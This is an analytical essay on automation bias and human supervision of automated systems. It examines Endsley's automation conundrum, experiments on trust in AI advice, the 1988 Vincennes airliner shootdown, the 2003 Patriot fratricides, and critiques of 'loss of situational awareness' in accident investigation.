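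Separating the causes still matters because they call for different responses. More time would help an overloaded operator but might not help a complacent one, who already had time to check and didn't. Automation can even cause overload. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

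The word "complacency" is also slightly unfair in some cases. Monitoring a machine that rarely errs takes attention away from other things, so a sensible person will check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one. This becomes a mistake when they check less than the stakes justify, and with a weapon the stakes may justify many checks that find nothing wrong.

### The automation conundrum

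Endsley generalizes the out-of-the-loop problem as the "automation conundrum". The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what they need to know and be able to take over. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023), written 40 years after Bainbridge's paper, she argues that AI makes this problem worse.

Her main reason is that people need a mental model of the machine as well as of the situation. Older automation followed rules that an operator could, in principle, learn. A system based on machine learning has no such rules to learn, and even its developers may not know which features of a scene it relies on. Users have to work out its strengths and weaknesses from experience, and an update can then make their conclusions wrong without their noticing. If the AI communicates in fluent language, a wrong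 answer may also sound as assured as a right one.

A machine's recommendation also changes how people look at the evidence. Endsley writes that they tend to anchor on it and then gather information to agree or disagree with it, which favours information that confirms it. So a person and a machine are not two independent checks. If each missed 10% of errors, and their misses were unrelated, only 1% of errors would get past both. If the person starts from the machine's answer, he will probably miss many of the same errors, and the share that gets past both will be much closer to 10%.

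People are also bad at noticing that their awareness has dropped. In a study of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 15% reported a wandering mind or driving while tired. She suggests both beliefs may be partly right. Drivers using Autopilot can look around more, so they are sometimes more aware than when driving manually, but at other times their attention wanders. Their awareness becomes more variable, so an average score would hide the most important moments.

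Endsley's list of ironies begins with the claim that AI is "still not that intelligent". She was writing about the chatbots of early 2023, and the claim has dated quickly. The conundrum doesn't depend on that claim, and if she is right about the conundrum, the problem grows as AI improves. But experiments on awareness have had mixed results, so the evidence doesn't support the conundrum as a rule for all automation. It also concerns only the supervisor, and a less aware supervisor and a better machine may together still make fewer mistakes than an alert supervisor and a worse machine.

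### When a better machine lets more errors through

A better machine can leave more errors uncaught if its supervisor relaxes. In a hypothetical example, an older machine makes 20 errors in 1,000 proposals, and its supervisor, who has learned to expect them, catches 80% and misses 4. A better machine makes only 10 errors, but its supervisor has relaxed, catches 30% and misses 7.

| | Older machine | Better machine |
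|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 proposals | 20 | 10 |
| Share the supervisor catches | 80% | 30% |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 7 |

The number of errors that get through is the number the machine makes multiplied by the share the supervisor misses. The better machine makes half as many errors, but the share missed rises three and a half times, from 20% to 70%. The example therefore assumes that vigilance falls faster than the error rate. In this example, the better machine is safer only if the supervisor catches more than 60% of its errors.

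This effect has a limit. A machine that makes only three errors in 1,000 proposals would let fewer errors through than the older one even if its supervisor missed all three. The danger is greatest when a machine is reliable enough that people relax but still makes enough errors to need supervision.

The best evidence for the assumption comes from a 2016 review of automation bias by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes its conclusion that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy rose and fell. This supports the idea that steady success makes people check less. The example, however, depends on how much less they check when the error rate falls from 2% to 1%, which this finding doesn't show.

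Supervisors could also catch a smaller share of errors without becoming less attentive. Engineers tend to fix a machine's obvious errors first, and those that remain may be hard for even an alert person to spot. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs. If this is why the catch rate falls, telling supervisors to pay more attention would achieve little.

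The example also leaves out the errors that supervisors add. The older machine makes 980 correct proposals. If its alert supervisor wrongly rejects 1% of them, he adds about ten errors, more than twice the four he lets through. Such errors can be as deadly as misplaced trust. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected its output. Any comparison of two machines should count both kinds of error.

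### Who follows a machine's advice?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. The participants were 9,016 adults from nine countries, about 1,000 from each, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and a time limit of ten or seven seconds.

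In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser had either completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it. The advice was randomly right or wrong. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time.

How often people changed their answer after advice from the AI depended on their background in AI, a measure that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The chance was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people with some knowledge trust it too much, and experts know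 when to question it.

The curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right, so it measures reliance rather than bias. The task was also very hard. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser, and doing so is sensible if he believes it has been extensively tested. The far end of the curve also represents only the 25 participants who answered both questions about AI correctly.

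Another result bears more directly on judgement and is a better reason than the curve to think experience helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI changed their answers for the better only about half the time, as one would expect if they could not tell good advice from bad. Those with the most background did so almost 70% of the time.

### Cadets at West Point

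In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were aged 25 or under. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

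These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, cadets had an estimated chance of about 8% of following it and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, background in AI and performance in practice. The true gap may be wider, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, and more cadets probably started with the right answer. They had got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians.

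The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the same information made almost no difference to the civilians. Attention to testing is desirable in an officer who has to decide how far to trust a new system.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets differed from the civilians in many other ways. They answered three years later, were much better at the task, and may have taken a test of aircraft recognition more seriously than members of a survey panel did. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the other factors were included, which doesn't fit well with the theory that knowledge of AI protects people.

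The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than excessive trust, but this figure is probably far too high. The analysis seems to count as rejections the rounds where the AI agreed with an answer that was already correct, so there was nothing to change. It covers 1,592 trials for the civilians, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which 702 people would have received any advice from the AI.

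The more serious limitation for the out-of-the-loop problem is that the "AI" was a script. Cadets spent about 12 minutes on the whole survey, which was too short for them to become used to a reliable machine. They also made each identification themselves before seeing any advice, so the experiment could not detect errors of omission. An operator who approves a working system's proposals for weeks, and seldom finds one wrong, has far more opportunity to stop checking them.

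## What went wrong in automated air defence in 1988 and 2003?

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. None of the aircraft was attacking. The Vincennes's computers correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew believed a fighter was diving at them, whereas the Patriot errors began in the computers.

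### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that joins a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. Its tapes recorded what the radar detected and which buttons most operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), and the tapes let him compare the crew's memories with what actually happened, which is rarely possible after a real battle. The tapes did not cover the consoles of the captain and his two main advisers, so nobody knows what was on their screens.

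The crew had reasons to expect an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, and revised rules then stressed that captains did not have to wait for the first shot. During a battle with US ships in April 1988, Iranian fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both military and civilian traffic. Iran had since moved F-14 fighters there, and intelligence warned of trouble around the Fourth of July.

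On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from the Vincennes. Captain William Rogers pursued the gunboats and opened fire at 9:43. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office, adds that the Vincennes had crossed into Iranian waters against standing orders, which the Navy at first withheld. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai four minutes after Rogers opened fire, 27 minutes behind schedule.

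| Ship's time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away, sending a code of the type airliners use | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 9:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | Radio warnings begin |
| 9:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | The identification supervisor reports a military code, and the label changes to F-14 |
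| 9:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight |
| 9:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire, and the warnings continue |
| 9:53 | 16 miles and 11,230 feet, then 14 miles and 12,000 feet | An operator begins to report falling altitude, and Rogers decides to fire |
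| 9:54 | 10 miles and 12,950 feet at launch, 8 miles and 13,500 feet at impact | Several men later remember an aircraft at about 7,800 feet, descending |

Rogers had known of the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and spent most of that time on the gunboats, which he considered the more urgent threat. At 9:50 one of the ship's two guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment across the combat information centre, the darkened room where the crew ran the battle.

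### A code from the airfield

Ships identify aircraft partly by sending a radio query, which the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both answer in what the Navy called Mode III, but only military aircraft answer in Mode II. Flight 655 replied in Mode III throughout, with the code 6760, but the identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply of 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

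The reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. When the supervisor selected the airliner's track at take-off, his equipment began listening for replies from that spot. The airliner's symbol moved across his screen as it flew away, but the listening area had to be moved by hand, and he left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The weather that morning was bending radio signals along the surface of the sea, so a transmission from the airfield could reach the ship, and the indicator displayed it as though it belonged to the selected track.

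The main Aegis computers never attached the military code to Flight 655, but the supervisor had read a real signal on a piece of the ship's equipment whose design made it easy to assign the signal to the wrong aircraft. The usual summary, that the machine was right and the people were wrong, is therefore too simple. Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also noted in his review of the investigation that Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another. It supplied a code, a course, a speed and an altitude, and the crew had to work out what they meant. Some later accounts therefore go too far when they say that Aegis identified an airliner and the crew overruled it.

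When the track appeared, the supervisor checked the airline schedule for a civilian flight that matched it. According to Cox, he found none because the room was dark, the times involved different time zones and the flight was late.

After that, the aircraft's silence counted against it. In the previous month, US ships in the region had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A sailor could reasonably have learned that a challenged aircraft was usually military. But these figures cover only the aircraft that the ships chose to challenge, and many more airliners were flying in the region. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's air traffic control centre in a single week that July.

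The airliner's pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to monitor the distress frequency. Fogarty also criticised the standard warnings for not making clear which aircraft they addressed, and recommended that ships read out the aircraft's transponder code.

### The dive that did not happen

The crew's belief that the aircraft was descending is harder to explain than the mistaken code, because every console reading contradicted it. The tactical information coordinator, who was mainly responsible for this belief, reported correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. He then began to report that it was descending, and Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later.

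Fogarty brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy, who suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation: once the coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking, he may have unconsciously altered what he saw to fit that belief. He was certainly agitated, and he repeated his warnings whenever there was a gap in the talk on the internal circuit because he feared that his superiors had forgotten the aircraft. By the end he was reportedly yelling.

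Fogarty also suggested a more mundane possibility, that the coordinator may have confused range with altitude, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. The numbers fit this rather well. As the aircraft closed from 15 miles to 10, it climbed from about 11,000 feet to 13,000, so its range in miles was similar to its altitude in thousands of feet, but the range was falling. Anyone who confused the two would report a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, the rate the coordinator gave. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

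Thirty-three seconds after the first missile hit, the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell towards the sea. At least one man who remembered that figure had apparently seen it then but misremembered when.

Cox explains the reported descent differently. Aegis first numbered the airliner's track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number assigned by another ship, USS Sides. The system later reused 4474 for a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone answered, correctly for the jet, that it was descending at 450 knots. Fogarty's timeline offers some support, since one operator briefly selected a track 4474 that was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. After the shooting, the crew reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but that isn't quite the mix-up Cox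 describes. Both errors may have occurred, and a crew that already expected a dive would have made either one more easily.

The displays made such an error hard to catch. The four large screens in front of the captain showed each track's position, course and speed, but could not show altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on the small readout at each console, among about ten other items. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to remember the last number and compare it with the new one.

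The ship's organisation had also removed a check. For the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where the officer also had to talk on the radio. An inexperienced officer took his old post. The coordinator thought this new superior was weak and in effect took the lead himself. The senior officer said he "had no reason to doubt" the men who reported a dive, and he passed on their reports without looking at the readout directly in front of him.

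### Would a correct altitude have saved the airliner?

The officers who reviewed the case disagreed. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in the Aegis computers. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a dive "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted it. He thought an unidentified aircraft that was heading for the ship from a military airfield and ignoring warnings during a battle would have remained a suspected enemy at any altitude, and could have attacked even at 13,000 feet.

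Crowe is right about what a cautious captain had to consider, but he may underrate the effect of the reported dive on Rogers. Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, then held back because the ship had detected no fighter radar from the aircraft. He was still weighing the evidence when the report of a dive came.

David Carlson, captain of the Sides, about 18 miles away, correctly judged that the aircraft was not a threat. He saw that it was climbing steadily, gave off no fighter radar signals and didn't react when he pointed his missile radar at it. But he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, knew more than he did, and according to Cox he kept his assessment to himself. His task was also easier, because the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship and he wasn't in a gun battle.

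### What the Navy changed

The Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the programme to the incidents involving the Vincennes and the Stark, whose captain did not fire on the jet that attacked his ship. Including the Stark mattered because a programme based only on the Vincennes might have made crews slower to shoot, and so more likely to hold fire against a real attacker.

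The TADMUS researchers thought that most earlier decision aids had addressed the wrong problem by helping officers to generate and compare options. Drawing on studies of experienced people such as firefighters and emergency staff, they argued that experts under time pressure spend most of their effort working out what kind of situation they are in, and that the right action is then often fairly obvious. Experts identify the situation by recognising familiar patterns or, when the facts conflict, by building a story that accounts for them.

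The team designed displays to support both kinds of reasoning. An officer judging an aircraft may need about a dozen facts, and two or three are rarely enough. For example, an aircraft above 20,000 feet is generally not a threat and one below 10,000 feet is more suspicious, but many fly in between, as Flight 655 did for its last minute or two. The history of each reading helps, so the prototype displays brought the facts about a track together and showed how they were changing. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that existing equipment had served even experienced officers poorly in baseline tests.

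Such a display would have made the airliner's climb much harder to miss. But helping people build stories may not always be good. The crew of the Vincennes had a coherent story, in which an F-14 had taken off to support the gunboats, and they needed something to make them doubt it.

The training half of the programme dealt with the team. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, describes a version from the late 1990s for students at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers. It began with two and a half hours of computer lessons on decision making, followed by a half-hour workshop on four aspects of teamwork: exchanging information, communicating clearly, backing each other up and taking the initiative. Teams of six then fought two simulated air-defence scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. After the first, an instructor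 replayed the fight on the new display, stopped it at difficult moments and had the team identify its own mistakes. After the second, the student playing the captain led the review.

The coordinator on the Vincennes communicated a great deal and took plenty of initiative, but the team lacked backup, meaning someone who would notice a colleague's error and correct it.

Johnston and colleagues write that the programme's first seven years had shown separate benefits from the displays and the training. When they wrote, a final experiment was testing the two together, with eight teams using both and eight using neither, and four teams had finished. The programme had trouble getting observers to agree on how well a team had made its decisions, so modest differences between teams are hard to trust. The teams also fought in simulators, where nobody believed the aircraft on the screen might kill them.

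### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The Army learned much less from the Vincennes. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, later reviewed 20 years of human-factors documents on Patriot and found no mention of the Vincennes or of similar failures in other industries. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) criticises this omission fairly bluntly and faults his own profession too.

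Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with the operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) says an engineer told him the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been hostile. Patriot works in lower airspace full of friendly and civilian aircraft, and the Army's original guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to handle each step by hand.

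The first mistaken shooting in 2003 began when a Patriot battery's software classified a returning Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. This made the battery itself the apparent target, so the crew could fire in self-defence without asking a higher headquarters. The classification also left them less than ten seconds to decide, according to Hawley.

Other safeguards had already failed. A British board of inquiry found that the Tornado did not respond to the battery's coded identification query, probably because of a fault in the aircraft, and that the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were also broad, covering weapons from around the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so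 the crew relied on a neighbouring unit for contact with headquarters and could see little of the wider air picture. They had almost no way to check the wrong classification that they accepted.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could choose a target but not fire. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But only the standby setting had been preventing the system from firing, so the first launcher fired automatically when it became ready.

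According to Hawley, there was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the expected position, and found the F/A-18. In his 2007 report, Hawley had written that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. His later, more detailed account describes a different failure, in which the software misread interference and the crew may never have known an aircraft was there.

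The officer in the F/A-18 case had not yet decided to accept the machine's judgement, so this case also doesn't quite fit the idea that the crew accepted it. His mental model of his own weapon was wrong because he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not stopping the missile after launch, which Hawley considered unjust.

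The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, then barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so the order largely took Patriot out of the war. The F/A-18 shootdown pushed commanders away from shooting quickly, the opposite of the effect of the attack on the Stark.

### Two out of eleven

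US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, which gives the often-quoted friendly-fire rate of 18%. Hawley later wrote that two of 11 "ballistic missile engagements" were mistakes. His earlier description of 11 engagements of all kinds is correct, because the software had classified one of the two aircraft, a Tornado, as an anti-radiation missile.

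The 18% figure is the share of Patriot's engagements that were against friendly aircraft, not the chance that a friendly aircraft flying past a battery would be shot down. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot destroyed roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The figure also depends on how much the enemy fired. If Iraq had launched 90 missiles and Patriot had hit them all, the same two errors would have given a rate of about 2%, with no improvement in the crews or software.

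Eleven events are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were independent, the data would be compatible with an underlying rate from about 2% to 52%. They weren't independent, because the second shooting took place under a procedure that commanders had invented in response to the first.

### "Trusting the system without question"

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain the shootings. He already saw what he called a "lack of vigilance" among operators and an "absolute trust in automation", and the study became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed people and watched crews train.

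They placed most of the responsibility above the operators. Tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The developers did not fully fix this, and the warnings did not reach the people who wrote the training and procedures. After the apparent success of 1991, Patriot's culture came to emphasise "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews practised fixed drills and passed by performing them correctly, so they had little experience of the system being wrong. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the key posts. Hawley argues that the conditions for automation bias were in place by the time the war began. He calls the operators' trust "unwarranted" but does not treat it as a personal failing.

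His best-known conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is a "de facto fully automated system". A crew that can't tell the system's good recommendations from its bad ones adds little by approving them.

The team's account may make the causes look too neat, because the team set out to explain how the shootings had become almost inevitable. The same culture and training also preceded nine successful engagements. "Lack of vigilance" describes the Tornado case especially poorly, because a more alert crew would still have had under ten seconds, no reply to their query and little contact with anyone better informed.

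Hawley's account is more convincing than most explanations after an accident, partly because he had written an early version of the argument in 1992. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that it predicted everything that happened. A 2006 Army test of revised Patriot software also supports his account, because crews still shot at simulated friendly aircraft under conditions like those of 2003. That result makes bad luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the problem was trust and how much was software.

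The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, put more weight on equipment and on how the Army had deployed it. It found that Patriot's identification equipment performed very poorly, as exercises had already shown. The links between Patriot and other forces did not give crews a shared picture of the air. The Army had set up the software, displays and procedures for heavy missile attacks, although friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. With some 60 American and allied batteries watching that traffic, even a very rare error was likely to occur somewhere.

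The Board and Hawley agreed on much of the remedy. Hawley reports that the Board wanted more of a "man-in-the-loop" approach, and training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". But their diagnoses differ, and the difference affects spending decisions. Better training would do little for a battery with no working identification or data link, while the officer in the F/A-18 case could not have learned from a better data link what his order was about to do.

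### Patriot and Aegis

On the Vincennes, people made each important decision. The crew labelled the track, the captain asked his headquarters to agree, and he turned a firing key himself. The ship had one weapon in an automatic mode, a short-range gun for last-ditch defence, but the crew had set it to hold fire. The Patriot batteries with their launchers on standby were set up similarly, but with the Army's main missile rather than a gun that reaches a mile or two.

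The Navy also used many more people than the Army. The Vincennes had more than a dozen watch positions for air defence, and its senior air-defence officer had served aboard for five years. Two people controlled a Patriot battery from a van. After 2003 the Army tried out a larger command post, which Hawley compares to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, because it judged that two people in a van were no longer enough.

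The Vincennes is an awkward model for that reform because a room full of qualified people did not catch the error, and some of them passed it on. Three others supported the coordinator's report of a dive, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently. If they were repeating what they had heard, the captain had only one observation, though he seemed to have four. When an officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, the captain only raised a hand in reply. Extra people make a crew safer only if some of them check the evidence themselves and can get the captain to listen.

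The cases therefore support different remedies. The crew of the Vincennes needed to doubt each other, and believing the computer might have saved Flight 655, because every console showed it climbing. Patriot crews already tended to believe the computer, and doubting it might have helped a crew that had time and a second source of information. The Vincennes is not good evidence that people trust automation too much, and the Patriot shootings do not show that human approval would have prevented them. Three disasters also cannot show how often crews get it right, and an operator who correctly holds fire seldom prompts an investigation, although Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses by Patriot in 1991.

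## Does "loss of awareness" explain an accident?

Saying that a crew lost situational awareness often describes an accident fairly but does little to explain why they did not know what was going on. The reason may lie in their equipment, their orders or their own inattention. Critics have made this complaint since the 1990s. They are largely right about accident investigations, but less so about experiments, where researchers can measure awareness before anyone knows how the mission will end.

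### Circular explanations

In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution* (1995), John Flach warned against presenting awareness as "the cause of itself". If a pilot fails to respond to a threat, an investigator might infer that the pilot had lost awareness, then give that loss as the reason for the failure. This explanation adds nothing, because the failure is the only evidence that the pilot had lost awareness.

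That November, Flach took the argument further at a conference whose papers make up Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). He compares awareness to caloric, a substance that scientists once thought heated objects by flowing into them. Caloric does not exist, but Flach notes that the calorie is still an important measure. Measurements of awareness could similarly remain useful even if awareness is not a thing in the head that makes people perform well.

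In *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker applies Flach's argument to complacency. Investigators say that a crew lost awareness because they were complacent, but their evidence of complacency is that the crew lost awareness. To avoid this circular reasoning, they would need separate evidence of complacency, such as a recording of the crew skipping a check.

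Charles Billings, who had worked on cockpit automation at NASA, told the same conference that deficient awareness "doesn't 'cause' anything". He wanted investigators to name something more specific, such as diverted attention or too little time to gather data. His claim seems slightly too strong, since a driver who doesn't know that a train is coming drives on partly because he doesn't know. But that is the least informative part of the explanation, and an investigator who stops there has learned little about how to prevent another collision.

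Vague definitions make circular explanations easier. Under the US Air Staff's definition, for example, a pilot who fumbles a missile launch has automatically lost awareness, so no fumble could count against the theory that losing awareness causes errors. In 1991 Nadine Sarter and David Woods complained that the phrase had become ubiquitous and that people mostly used it intuitively (quoted in Salas, Prince and colleagues' *Situation Awareness and Team Performance*, 1995). In 2004 Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticized the concept more broadly, calling awareness a folk model, a familiar label that people substitute for an explanation and that no evidence could refute.

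Investigators often attribute accidents to a loss of situational awareness. Salas and colleagues cite a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps that found lack of awareness to be the leading cause. According to Dekker, 85% of the reports that Australia's transport safety investigators produced in 1996 referred to a loss of awareness. It may appear so often because it is extremely important, or because the term is so broad that it fits almost any accident. Accident reports alone can't show which, because they leave out crews who were just as unaware but landed safely.

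Even when "loss of awareness" doesn't explain an accident, it can point to something that needs explaining. Dekker criticises a 1999 study that attributed more incidents to loss of awareness when the captain was flying than when the first officer was. The study may not have found a cause, but the difference is a good reason to ask what captains stop doing when they take the controls.

### Hindsight

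After an accident, investigators know which fact mattered. Suppose a watch officer has to keep track of 50 facts, and even good officers usually know only 45 of them. On an ordinary day nobody asks about the other five. If not knowing one of those five leads to a collision, an investigator can truthfully say that the officer was unaware of something vital, even though he knew as much as on any other day. Dekker describes a loss of awareness as only "what you knew then versus what I know now".

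The word "loss" can also mislead. Lloyd Hitchcock, in the 1993 conference volume edited by Gilson and colleagues, doubted that people in such accidents ever lacked a picture of the world. He thought that wrong pictures caused far more trouble than missing ones. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, had a detailed but wrong picture of an attacking F-14. Yet the editors' foreword lists the Vincennes among the accidents caused by a loss of awareness. This is true in a sense, but it leaves out the part the ship's equipment played.

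Richard Pew, speaking at the 1995 conference, offered a fairer way to judge what a crew knew. He distinguished three levels:

- **Ideal awareness** is everything that experts, working at leisure or even after the event, decide the crew needed to know.
- **Obtainable awareness** is the part of this that the crew could have acquired, given the information available and normal human limits.
- **Actual awareness** is what they knew.

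Better equipment or access to information is the remedy when obtainable awareness falls short of the ideal, while training may help when actual awareness falls short of the obtainable. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost no way to check the software's classification, so they probably could not have obtained most of the information they lacked. The Vincennes crew had the correct altitude on their consoles, so they could have obtained more of what they lacked, although the displays made the climb hard to see.

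Someone still has to judge what information was obtainable, and hindsight can distort that judgement too. Once we know that altitude mattered, we can easily forget that it was one of about ten items on a small readout.

### What experiments can answer

In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), her main reply to her critics, Endsley argues that their objections rest on misunderstandings of her model. Some had described it as a fixed chain of mental steps, cut off from the outside world. She answers that it includes a feedback loop between people and their surroundings. This answer addresses a misreading of the model, but not how investigators use the term.

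Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens had answered the folk-model charge more directly in 2008. They argued that awareness is distinct from performance, that researchers can measure awareness through behaviour, physiology and people's own reports, and that they can check a person's beliefs against the actual situation. They also thought theories in this field should predict performance and lead to testable design recommendations.

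Experiments can avoid the charge of circularity by measuring awareness separately from the outcome. With SAGAT, researchers freeze the simulation and question pilots before the fight is over. A pilot who answers well may still lose, and one who answers poorly may win, so the results could contradict the theory that awareness improves performance. So far they have supported it, but the association is only moderate, which suggests that awareness and performance are different things. In simulated fights between flights of F/A-18s, more accurate team awareness was associated with better results in some respects, but the benefit diminished as accuracy rose.

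The answer does not apply to every measure of awareness. The F-15 pilots who rated their colleagues barely distinguished awareness from general ability, so they may have inferred awareness from success.

Questions about the future are also harder to score fairly. Suppose the evidence best supports an attack from the north, and an officer judges that the enemy will probably attack from there, but the attack comes from the south. If researchers score him against what happened, he loses marks for bad luck, and the measure again depends partly on the outcome. In a 2015 commentary, Wickens strongly endorses the concept of awareness but singles out projection as a challenge.

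Accident investigators are in a much weaker position than experimenters. They cannot pause events before a crash to ask the crew what they believe, and they choose their questions already knowing which one mattered. Unless they have evidence of what people believed at the time, their explanations remain open to the charges of circularity and hindsight. A recording of an operator calling an airliner an F-14 before the missile launch is such evidence, because it shows his mistake independently of the outcome.

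Examiners can also test awareness outside the laboratory. US standards for pilots' flight tests require the applicant to be able to tell the examiner, at any time, the state of the flight, including the weather, terrain, traffic and fuel. The examiner can therefore discover that a pilot has lost track without waiting for an accident.

### Who takes the blame

Investigators tend to attribute loss of awareness to the person at the controls, not to those who designed the equipment or gave the orders. The people who wrote the Patriot crews' training had not heard the warnings about the software's errors, but it would sound odd to say they had lost situational awareness.

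In 2007 an American jet in Afghanistan bombed British troops by mistake and killed three of them. According to Dekker, the coroner found that the crew had lost "situational awareness" and were looking at the wrong village. It is useful to know that they were looking at the wrong village, but saying they had lost situational awareness adds little except a judgement on the crew. To prevent another such bombing, we would need to know why they were looking at the wrong village. Several possible reasons involve people who were not in the aircraft. The crew might have misheard the coordinates, their display might have made two villages look alike, or the procedures might have given troops on the ground no way to check.

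John Hawley's review of the Patriot shootings was better in this respect. The general who asked for it already suspected a lack of vigilance, and the inquiry could easily have ended there. But Hawley's team looked beyond the operators and placed most of the responsibility above them.

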